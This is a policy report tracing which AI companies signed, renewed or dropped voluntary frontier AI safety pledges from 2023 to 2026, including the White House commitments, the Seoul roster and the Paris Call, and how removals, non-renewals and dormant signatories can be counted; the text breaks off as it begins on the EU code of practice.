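# Which companies joined and left the frontier AI safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

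## What the pledges are, and what counts as joining or leaving

Frontier AI safety pledges are sets of voluntary promises that AI companies make, usually to a government, about how they will test, protect and report on their most capable models. Seven companies made the first of these pledges at the White House in July 2023, and governments in Europe, Asia and North America have organised others since. Most pledges come with a public list of the companies that agreed, but these lists often don't show current membership. Some have not been updated for well over a year, and a company can stop building advanced AI and still be listed.

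A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that it can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering questions, unlike a system that can only read X-rays. Because the highest capability keeps rising, a company that trained a leading model in 2023 and nothing since has no frontier model in 2026, even if customers still use the old one. To stay at the frontier, a company has to continue frontier training, which means training new models from scratch at a scale meant to match the leading developers.

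### Why governments asked for promises

In 2023 the Biden administration wanted safeguards in place sooner than it could write rules, and companies could start on voluntary commitments at once. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and the administration consulted twenty other governments while it developed the commitments. When the White House announced a second group of companies in September, it called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The administration was preparing an executive order and said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation.

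The companies made eight promises. They would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and the administration gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of the most significant risks. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

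The September announcement contains no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for withdrawing one. That is understandable, since there is little reason to write membership rules for a stopgap if legislation will replace it.

Later pledges were also voluntary, though the expectations behind them changed. In May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from frontier models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

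President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. By then, Trump was telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. Pledges of this kind have therefore served both as a temporary measure until laws are passed and, more or less, as a substitute for those laws.

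### The rosters

A roster is a published list of the companies that have agreed to a given set of safety commitments. A company on the list is a signatory, whether or not anybody put pen to paper, and the government or body that invites the companies and publishes the list is the convener. These are the rosters and near-rosters from 2023 to 2026:

| Date | Pledge | Convener | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
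| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government | 7 |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | US government | 8 more, 15 in all |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korea | 16 |
| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | US government | 1 more, 16 in all |
| February 2025 | Seoul commitments, updated list | UK government | 4 more, 20 in all |
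| August 2025 onward | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | More than two dozen at first, with changes since |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Government of India | Several, Indian and foreign |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump | 6 |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | President Macron | 10 (9 on one official copy) |
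| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | No count in the announcement |

A company joins a pledge when its name is added to the roster, which has happened in different ways. For the Accord, Trump posted the text online with a page of signatures, including those of the chief executives of Google, Anthropic and Meta. "Super intelligence" in the Accord's title is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. In September 2023, the Biden administration named eight companies in a press announcement. The British government made the later additions to the Seoul roster by editing a web page.

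Signing a pledge is also weak evidence that a company builds frontier models. The September 2023 group included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are known for design, data analysis and business software. Their signing made sense because the promises covered AI systems generally. It would therefore be wrong to treat the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 as fifteen frontier developers and count how many remain.

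It is unclear which companies have joined the Dumfries House Principles. The King invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, "and other major technology companies", as organisations whose people took part in developing the text, but it calls none of them a signatory. In the trade press, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. They may be, but Ditchley's announcement doesn't establish it. An OpenAI executive welcomes the Principles there, which is not the same as agreeing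 to them. Without a list of signatories, the Principles are of little use for counting departures.

### Removal, non-renewal and dormancy

When people say a company has "left" a safety pledge, they mean one of several events, each of which requires different evidence.

A removal is the deletion of a company's name from a roster, as has happened to a few names on the European Union's list. Showing a removal requires either two dated copies of the same roster, the earlier with the name and the later without it, or a log of changes. The British government keeps such a log for the Seoul roster on *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). As of June 2026, the log had two entries, one for the first publication on 21 May 2024 and one for the addition of further organisations, and its last update was on 7 February 2025. Neither entry is a removal.

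Comparing two copies of a pledge from different publishers is not enough to show that a company joined or left, because the copies can differ, as they do for the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists ten companies and six states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, was published the next day and lists nine companies and nine states. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI, a developer based in Tokyo.

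The Canadian page notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra states, but Sakana AI's absence is harder to explain. The company may have withdrawn overnight, or an official may have worked from a different draft. The copies do differ in wording, since the Dutch text, like Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas that need quick results, and the Canadian text omits it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted ten companies, including Sakana AI, on the evening of 10 November, but she also listed only six states, so she probably relied on the earlier list. Without a statement from the company or the French government, this should be recorded as a discrepancy between copies, not as a removal.

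Non-renewal means that a company on an earlier roster is missing from a later one. For example, Amazon and Microsoft made the Seoul commitments in 2024 but attended the 2026 White House meeting on the Accord without signing it, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

Whether a company counts as a non-renewal depends on which two rosters are compared. From Seoul to the Accord, Microsoft is a non-renewal and Google is not. From Seoul to the Paris Call, Google is the non-renewal, because Microsoft signed the Call six weeks after the Accord and Google did not. Neither company took back anything it promised in Seoul by not signing a later pledge. The Paris text cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, which suggests that its drafters saw it as an addition to them.

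Amazon and Microsoft were at the White House and evidently had the chance to sign. France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI are also on the Seoul roster, but they are probably absent from the Accord only because the White House had gathered American companies. A non-renewal means only that a company is on the earlier list and not the later one. Finding out whether it refused to sign takes reporting like Stan's.

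A dormant signatory is a company that remains on a pledge's roster after it has stopped training frontier models. One example is Inflection AI, a start-up among the White House's original seven signatories. The term applies only to companies that once trained frontier models, so it excludes Palantir. A dormant signatory has not necessarily broken a promise, since a company that releases no new models can't violate a pledge to test them before release. But the pledge then covers one fewer company that trains frontier models.

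### Why the categories need separate counts

If a pledge has no exit procedure and nobody updates its roster, a company that loses interest has no formal way to leave, and one that gives up frontier training has no reason to tell the convener. The roster can then only grow or stay the same. This is close to the actual state of the White House roster of 2023 and 2024. The pages on which the Biden administration announced its signatories are now in an archive, under a banner that describes the material as "frozen in time", so the count would remain sixteen even if every company abandoned the pledge in practice.

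Different ways of counting departures can give very different results. Suppose a roster lists twenty companies. Over two years, four of them stop frontier training and six do not appear on the next government's roster, with two companies in both groups. No company has been removed from the original list, so someone who looks only at that list will report that all twenty remain committed. Someone who adds the four to the six will report ten departures, which is also wrong, because only eight companies are involved and none has withdrawn from the original pledge. Of the sixteen that still train frontier models, four did not join the new roster, perhaps only because they disliked its wording or were not invited.

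Separate counts also help prevent a misreading of removals. A convener that maintains its roster will eventually delete names, perhaps only because of a merger or a clerical correction, while one that neglects its roster will delete none. If one list shows several removals and another shows none, part of the difference comes from upkeep, and it would be rash to conclude that the companies on the second list were more faithful to their promises. This problem affects the comparison between the EU's list and the Seoul list.

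### Four kinds of evidence

Official lists can show which companies a convener counted as signatories on a given date and, where dated copies or a log survive, when that changed. A company's announcements and filings, along with reporting on its deals and staff, can show that it gave up frontier training and roughly when. Model releases can show that a company was still training at the frontier up to a certain date. A gap in releases is weaker evidence that it has stopped, since it may be training a large model or keeping its best one for internal use. Compliance audits, in which outside researchers compare what signatories promised with what they published and did, can show whether a listed company has acted on its pledge in ways outsiders can check.

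## The White House list of 2023 and 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the White House commitments, in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. The White House announced each round separately, and the two documents that set out the commitments name no companies at all. Anyone who wants the full roster has to assemble it from three announcements:

| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
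| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

President Biden convened the first seven companies on the day of the announcement, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies that joined in September sent representatives to a meeting with Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, and other officials. FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* quotes one of the representatives, Akash Jain of Palantir, praising such discussions as a basis for "enacting safeguards without stopping AI development".

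Apple joined ten months later. The White House (2024) mentioned this in one sentence of a long statement about Biden's executive order on AI. It described the earlier signatories as "15 leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's decision was "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had introduced that June. By his account, Apple signed because it had started to sell AI features, which is different from competing at the frontier.

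### The eight commitments

The July and September documents contain the same eight commitments in the same order. Five of them apply only to models that meet a condition in a separate scope clause, and the other three apply regardless of what a company builds.

| Commitment | Only for models in scope? |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts, before major releases | Yes |
| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | No |
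| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Yes |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Yes |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Yes |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Yes |
| 7. Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change | No |

The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking or misusing them on purpose to find faults. They would check, among other things, whether a model could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also promised to protect their model weights by giving access only to staff who needed it for their jobs and setting up a programme to detect insider threats.

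The three promises without a scope test are much looser. Information sharing requires a company to set up or join a forum for safety standards, which an outsider can check. But it is hard to see how a large technology company could break a promise to support research on climate change or early cancer detection. How much a signatory committed to therefore depends largely on the scope clause, because a company with no model in scope has few obligations that anyone could hold it to.

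### Which models the commitments cover

The White House changed the scope clause between July and September. The July document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), limits the five commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those models were already on the market and were exempt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out this limit three days after the announcement.

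The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September document, uses a different threshold. It covers any model that is more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", regardless of how the model compares with the industry's frontier.

Suppose there were an agreed score for how powerful a model is, and the best model in the industry scored 100. A company whose own best model scores 60 releases one that scores 70. The July clause does not cover the new model, so the company has not promised to red-team it or publish a report on it. All five commitments apply to it under the September clause. Neither clause would cover a new model that scored 50.

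There is no agreed score for how powerful a model is overall. Both documents use the phrase "overall more powerful", but neither defines it or assigns anyone to apply it, so each company would presumably judge its own models.

The word "current" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the day of signing or the day a company releases a new model. If it means the day of signing, the July clause covers almost any serious model released in 2026, including small, cheap ones, because the comparison is with the frontier of July 2023. Under the other reading, the clause covers only a model that beats all others at its release, so a developer could avoid the five commitments by releasing the second-best model. The first reading seems more sensible, and the clause's list of 2023 models arguably supports it, but the wording permits either.

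The choice of reading matters less for the September clause. A company's newest flagship model will normally beat both its best model of 2023 and its best model of last month, so it is in scope on either reading. The two readings give different results mainly for smaller models that beat the company's 2023 flagship but not its latest one.

### Why the September companies are not a list of frontier developers

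If the White House had kept the July clause, Palantir could have signed without having to do anything under the five commitments unless it released a model stronger than GPT-4, which was never likely. Under the September clause, even a company well behind OpenAI would have to test and report on its next generative model that was stronger than its own previous best.

Other edits fit the same explanation. The September document adds that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles in developing AI. Companies have to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification that the July document lacks. The passages on red-teaming and information sharing also gained a proviso about privacy laws and contractual obligations, which would matter to firms such as Salesforce that handle other businesses' data. The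 White House did not explain the changes in its September announcement, but officials seem to have adapted a pledge for frontier developers to suit a wider group of companies.

A company could therefore join in September without having a frontier model or planning to train one. Some of the eight did train their own large models. Cohere built language models and Stability AI built image generators. Either may have been near the frontier of its field, but the September clause is not evidence that it was.

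The July roster is better evidence, though still imperfect. A promise about models beyond the industry's frontier matters mainly to a company that expects to build one, so the clause suggests that the White House saw the first seven companies as contenders. But the clause's example models come from only four of them, with none from Meta, Microsoft or Inflection AI, and the inclusion of Titan beside GPT-4 suggests a fairly broad view of which models were at the frontier.

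It is unclear which document Apple accepted, because the 2024 announcement does not identify it. The choice matters because Apple was not then a leading developer. The September clause would cover each new model that was Apple's best to date, while the July clause might cover none of its early models.

### How long the commitments last

The companies say in both documents, in identical wording, that they intend to keep their promises until there are binding rules on "substantially the same issues". Neither document gives an end date or a review date.

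The sentence also does not specify whose regulations count. The introduction to the July document refers to the administration's pursuit of bipartisan legislation, so its drafters probably had American federal law in mind. Since then, other jurisdictions have adopted binding rules that overlap with parts of the pledge. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and other regulations. The framework covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, which the first and third commitments also cover.

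A company that wanted to drop the pledge could argue that such laws have replaced it. The argument is not very strong, since a state law on severe risks does not cover research on bias or AI for cancer detection, and "substantially the same issues" seems to require more overlap than that. But no official or outside body is responsible for deciding when the condition has been met, so no one could overrule a company that adopted this reading.

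Both documents say that companies may make additional commitments, but neither has a clause about dropping a commitment or withdrawing altogether. Because the commitments are voluntary, a signatory can presumably stop following them at any time, and it has no duty to give notice or reasons. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT expected the commitments to provide "some measure of accountability" while binding rules went through the legislative process. Much of that accountability depended on whether the White House cared if companies kept their commitments.

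### After the change of administration

*US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) reported Donald Trump's vow to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. This did not cancel the companies' commitments, which were their own promises and which Trump had no power to withdraw. The order directed the federal government, and all the signatories except Apple had made their commitments before it was issued.

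The revocation still weakened the pledge politically. The Biden administration had presented the commitments as a step towards government action, and the order was the main action that followed. Without it, the companies' promises were a temporary measure with no federal replacement on the way.

The archiving of the Biden pages is much weaker evidence of a change in status. An outgoing president's website is archived at every handover, so the "frozen in time" banner is not a judgement on the commitments. The handover did, however, leave the list without its convener. The Trump administration does not appear to have said publicly whether the commitments lapsed or still hold. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, predicted before the inauguration that Trump would not honour them in full, but her forecast concerned the government's attitude rather than the companies' obligations.

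For its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories after Trump's election victory whether they would stick to the pledge. Three answered fairly directly. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through on its commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with policymakers or developing AI responsibly. In its statement, IBM also argued against "burdensome regulations", such as mandatory third-party audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop published no answer from the other seven: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir and Stability AI.

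Counting the silent companies as departures would be a mistake. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for progress reports and published their emails. Google, for example, replied on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration, with a list of its activities under the numbered commitments. Under information sharing, it cited its signature on the 2024 Seoul commitments as evidence that it had kept the earlier pledge.

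Amazon replied to the Brennan Center on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration. It wrote that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments", and cited its red-teaming and its invisible watermarks for generated images and video. Both emails are good evidence that neither company regarded itself as having left, in Amazon's case after Trump took office, but they are poor evidence of compliance because the companies were describing their own conduct.

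Anthropic came closest to withdrawing. A copy of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, dated 19 November 2024, lists the White House commitments among eight voluntary pledges. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a watchdog group's finding that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. The group was The Midas Project. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour them. By August 2025 they were back on Anthropic's list.

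Anthropic most likely took the entry down and later restored it. Its reasons are unclear, and critics could fairly ask why a company would delete a promise it meant to keep. But the deletion did not remove Anthropic from the roster, which Anthropic does not maintain, and Clark's statement is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal. A company's own web page is an unreliable guide to membership if an entry can disappear and return within months while the company's stated position stays the same.

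No signatory appears to have formally withdrawn. The White House announcements mention no departures, and neither do Anthropic's lists or the replies from Google and Amazon. FedScoop contacted all sixteen companies and reported none. A company could still have withdrawn by writing privately to the White House, or dropped the pledge without attracting attention. Most of these sources also date from before September 2025, so they might not show a later withdrawal.

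The list is solid evidence that these sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments by July 2024, but it does not show whether others were invited and refused. Elon Musk's xAI never appeared on it, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had failed to ask or the company had declined. xAI was willing to sign at least one later White House pledge, since Hiscott and Hendrycks list it among the six signatories of the 2026 Accord.

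The list also doesn't show which companies still train frontier models. Inflection AI, a dormant signatory, gave FedScoop one of the clearest assurances of any company. Nor does the list show whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their public disclosures and found large differences, with OpenAI highest at 83%.

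## The Seoul list of 2024 and the four companies added in 2025

Britain started its own round of company promises with the seven companies that had gone to the White House in July 2023. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to policies from all seven companies. Inflection AI may have been late, since the government's 27 October announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), names only the other six.

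The UK government also published a paper with nine practices for developers to consider, and acknowledged that companies had already promised six of them in July. An important addition was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much risk from a model would be too much, commits to safeguards for each level of risk, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. The White House had not asked for anything like this practice, which was the core of the Seoul commitments six months later.

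### What companies agreed at Bletchley Park

On the summit's second day, nine companies, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work together on testing the next generation of AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It names Google DeepMind separately from Google, which owns it.

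The document is a chair's summary of a meeting's conclusions, and it places few requirements on the companies. The companies accepted that governments have a role in testing models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. Most of the specific plans applied to governments, which would build their own testing capacity and work towards shared standards. The statement doesn't identify any model that a company had to submit or set a date for submission, and TechMarketView (2023) noted that the agreement was not legally binding.

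Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, described a firmer arrangement, telling reporters that the companies at the summit had given Britain "privileged access" to their technology, according to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to.

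Sources differ on whether xAI was part of the Bletchley agreement. The official statement includes it, but TechMarketView and Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* leave it out of otherwise identical lists. Infosecurity Magazine's later count of eight Bletchley companies on the Seoul list is also consistent with a Bletchley list that omits xAI. Perhaps the press worked from an earlier list. Counting nine companies is reasonable because the official statement is the better authority and Sunak named xAI among the companies that had granted access.

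All nine companies joined the Seoul list in May 2024. None dropped out between the two summits, although the Bletchley statement had required little of them.

### How xAI and Mistral AI came to sign

Neither xAI nor Mistral AI was on the White House list, probably mainly because both were so new in July 2023. Neither had released a model when the first seven companies made their commitments that month. Elon Musk had announced xAI only days earlier, and Mistral's founders had started the company that spring.

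Age is a less convincing explanation for xAI's absence from the later White House rounds. The company was two months old when eight more companies joined in September 2023 and a year old when Apple joined in July 2024. By then it had already signed in Seoul, so it had no general objection to voluntary pledges. Mistral's absence from the September round is easier to explain because it had not yet released a model. The White House accepted two other foreign companies, Cohere and Stability AI, in that round, so being French would not necessarily have kept Mistral out.

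Mistral was a slightly surprising signatory of the Seoul commitments, which put much of the responsibility for safety on the company that trains the model. A month before Bletchley, Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch had argued that this responsibility lay with the people who build applications. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared his company's models to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. Mistral may have changed its view, or it may have thought that severe risks were a special case.

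The British government's announcement in Seoul quoted xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the commitments helped to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

### The names on the Seoul roster

The United Kingdom and South Korea announced sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The British government added four more to its web page on 7 February 2025.

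| Based in | Signed by 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

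The wider geographic spread was deliberate. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed "better representation across the globe". The law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that Chinese and American companies had made the same commitments, because the two countries regulate technology so differently.

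Seven of the signatories had not been part of the Bletchley testing agreement. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists five of them as attendees: Cohere, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body. It does not list the other two, G42 and Zhipu.ai.

The UK government's list of Seoul summit participants differs from the list of companies that signed the commitments. Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom are on the participant list but did not sign, while Inflection AI and Zhipu.ai signed but are not on it. Both evidently agreed to the commitments, because the official announcement includes supportive statements from Inflection AI's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, and Zhipu.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang.

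The British government's description of the sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" was generous. Tencent attended the summit and Alibaba had attended the one at Bletchley, but neither was on the list. Some signatories, such as Samsung Electronics, were better known for other products than for leading AI models.

### What the signatories promised

The commitments consist of an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs, which fall under three outcomes:

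| Outcome | Paragraphs | What the organisation promises |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | I to V | Assess its frontier models, set limits on severe risk, and decide how to stay within them |
| Be accountable | VI | Assign people and resources to carry out the first five paragraphs |
| Be transparent | VII and VIII | Report publicly on its progress and explain what part outsiders play |

The introduction also lists existing good practices, which are the eight White House commitments of 2023, slightly reworded and in the same order. Naver, Mistral AI and xAI therefore promised to follow much the same practices as the White House signatories, though they never joined the White House commitments themselves. The Seoul version covers only frontier AI, whereas three of the White House commitments applied regardless of what a company built.

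The main new obligation was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its framework might set the threshold at substantial help, measured in tests with volunteers. The company would test the model before release and, where appropriate, during training. If the model reached the threshold, the company would add safeguards, perhaps training the model to refuse such requests and restricting who could use it. It would then assess the remaining risk. If no safeguard brought the risk below the threshold, Paragraph IV would require the company to stop.

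The companies choose their own thresholds. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the result. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* adds in its notes that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A promise merely to avoid "unacceptable harm" would fail that test, because no one could tell when the company had broken it.

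### Why signing cost more than in 2023

White House signatories had to test their models and report on them, but they did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. Seoul signatories promised to decide in advance what would make them hold one back. Holding back a model could be expensive for a company that has spent heavily on training it and has competitors about to release theirs.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the Paris deadline, while outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had tested a model properly. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

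OpenAI had already adopted a document of the required kind, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, so signing required less work from it than from a company such as Naver. For the best-prepared developers, signing mostly meant confirming an existing policy in front of governments, though it also made the policy harder to drop without comment. The Seoul commitments, unlike those of 2023, require a signatory that changes its approach to say so publicly and give reasons. This rule covers changes in how a company meets the commitments, but the text has no procedure for leaving them.

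Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that the new promises felt like "a classic case of empty promises", and complained about vague principles such as "trustworthy" and "ethical". His criticism understates the duty to set thresholds and publish them by a fixed date. But he had a point about enforcement, since the commitments contain no penalties and don't assign anyone to check compliance. Companies may also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk if published, and they largely judge for themselves what qualifies.

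The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this excludes a model only slightly behind the best, so a signatory that always trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models to assess. It could even argue that it need not publish a framework, because the framework is supposed to show how the company has handled "their frontier AI models". The more natural reading is that every signatory promised to publish one. The introduction includes all the listed organisations in that promise, and it would be odd for a company to sign a pledge whose main requirement it thought did not apply to it.

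### The companies that did not sign

Five of the fifteen companies that joined the White House list in 2023 have never been on the Seoul list: Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple is not on the Seoul list either, but in May 2024 it had not yet joined the White House list, so it had no earlier pledge to renew.

None of the six appears to have given a public reason, and it is unclear whether the organisers asked them to sign. Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had all attended the Bletchley summit, but none of the six is on the Seoul participants list. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that Seoul followed the same invitation list as Bletchley. If that included companies, those four would have had the chance to sign. But the passage mainly concerns governments, and the Seoul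 list has 18 companies and industry bodies compared with 40 at Bletchley, so the organisers may have invited fewer companies.

The pledge's scope probably explains some of the absences. Stability AI was known for image generators, which are not general-purpose models under the Seoul definition, and Palantir and Salesforce were not known for training leading models. But this explanation is incomplete, since IBM and Samsung Electronics both signed and weren't leading developers either.

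Adobe and Salesforce signed a second pledge in Seoul, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which the summit's South Korean hosts organized at a forum held alongside it. The Korea Times (2024) listed fourteen signatories, including Adobe, Salesforce, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, and Cisco joined in August. Eight companies signed both pledges in May: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics.

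The Business Pledge covers investment, education and access to AI as well as safety. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits companies to have risk management policies, but not to set thresholds or publish a framework by a given date. Its signatories also "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and say that they will work in line with them, but they do not make those commitments themselves. Adobe and Salesforce were willing to support the summit's aims in this looser form, so a general objection to safety pledges is unlikely to explain their absence from the frontier list. A report that a company signed "the Seoul pledge" needs checking, because the phrase could refer to either document.

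### The four additions and the update log

The UK government continued to maintain the Seoul list after a change of ruling party, unlike the White House with its own list. Sunak's Conservatives lost office in July 2024, and the four new companies were added seven months later under a Labour government.

The additions came three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, noticed the edited page and identified the new companies. Magic is a Californian start-up that aims to build human-level AI by automating research and programming. MiniMax makes language models and character chatbots, 01.AI specialises in openly available models, and Nvidia mainly designs chips. The technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment, so the reason for the timing is unknown. The four may have wanted to be on the list when the summit began, or officials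 may have been updating the page before it.

Nvidia signed the White House commitments in September 2023 and attended the Bletchley summit, but it was not on the Seoul list in May 2024. That summer it was in the same position as Adobe and Palantir, which had also signed the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones. Nvidia had joined the Seoul list by February 2025, which shows that a company's failure to renew can be temporary.

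The government's log records the February change only as "Additional organisations added to the existing list", without naming them. To find out who joined, a reader has to compare an older copy of the roster with the current one. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy from 22 September 2024 that has the original sixteen names. This supports the log, which records no change to the roster over the summer.

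The log gives the date of each edit, but any of the four companies could have accepted the commitments weeks before an official updated the page. The log also doesn't record invitations that companies declined. It shows no removals, so all twenty names were apparently still on the list in June 2026.

The page does not show whether a signatory is still active. It lists 01.AI the same way as OpenAI, even though 01.AI has retreated from frontier training. It also does not show which signatories have published a framework, the one obligation that had a deadline. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, records this in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

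## The EU code of practice and the Frontier Model Forum: lists that are kept up to date

Unlike the White House and Seoul lists, the European Union's list of signatories has lost names, eight of them between April and August 2026. None of the eight had signed the White House or Seoul commitments, and the best-known AI developers on the list all stayed.

The list belongs to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, whereas the White House and Seoul commitments were not tied to any law.

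### A voluntary way to comply with a law

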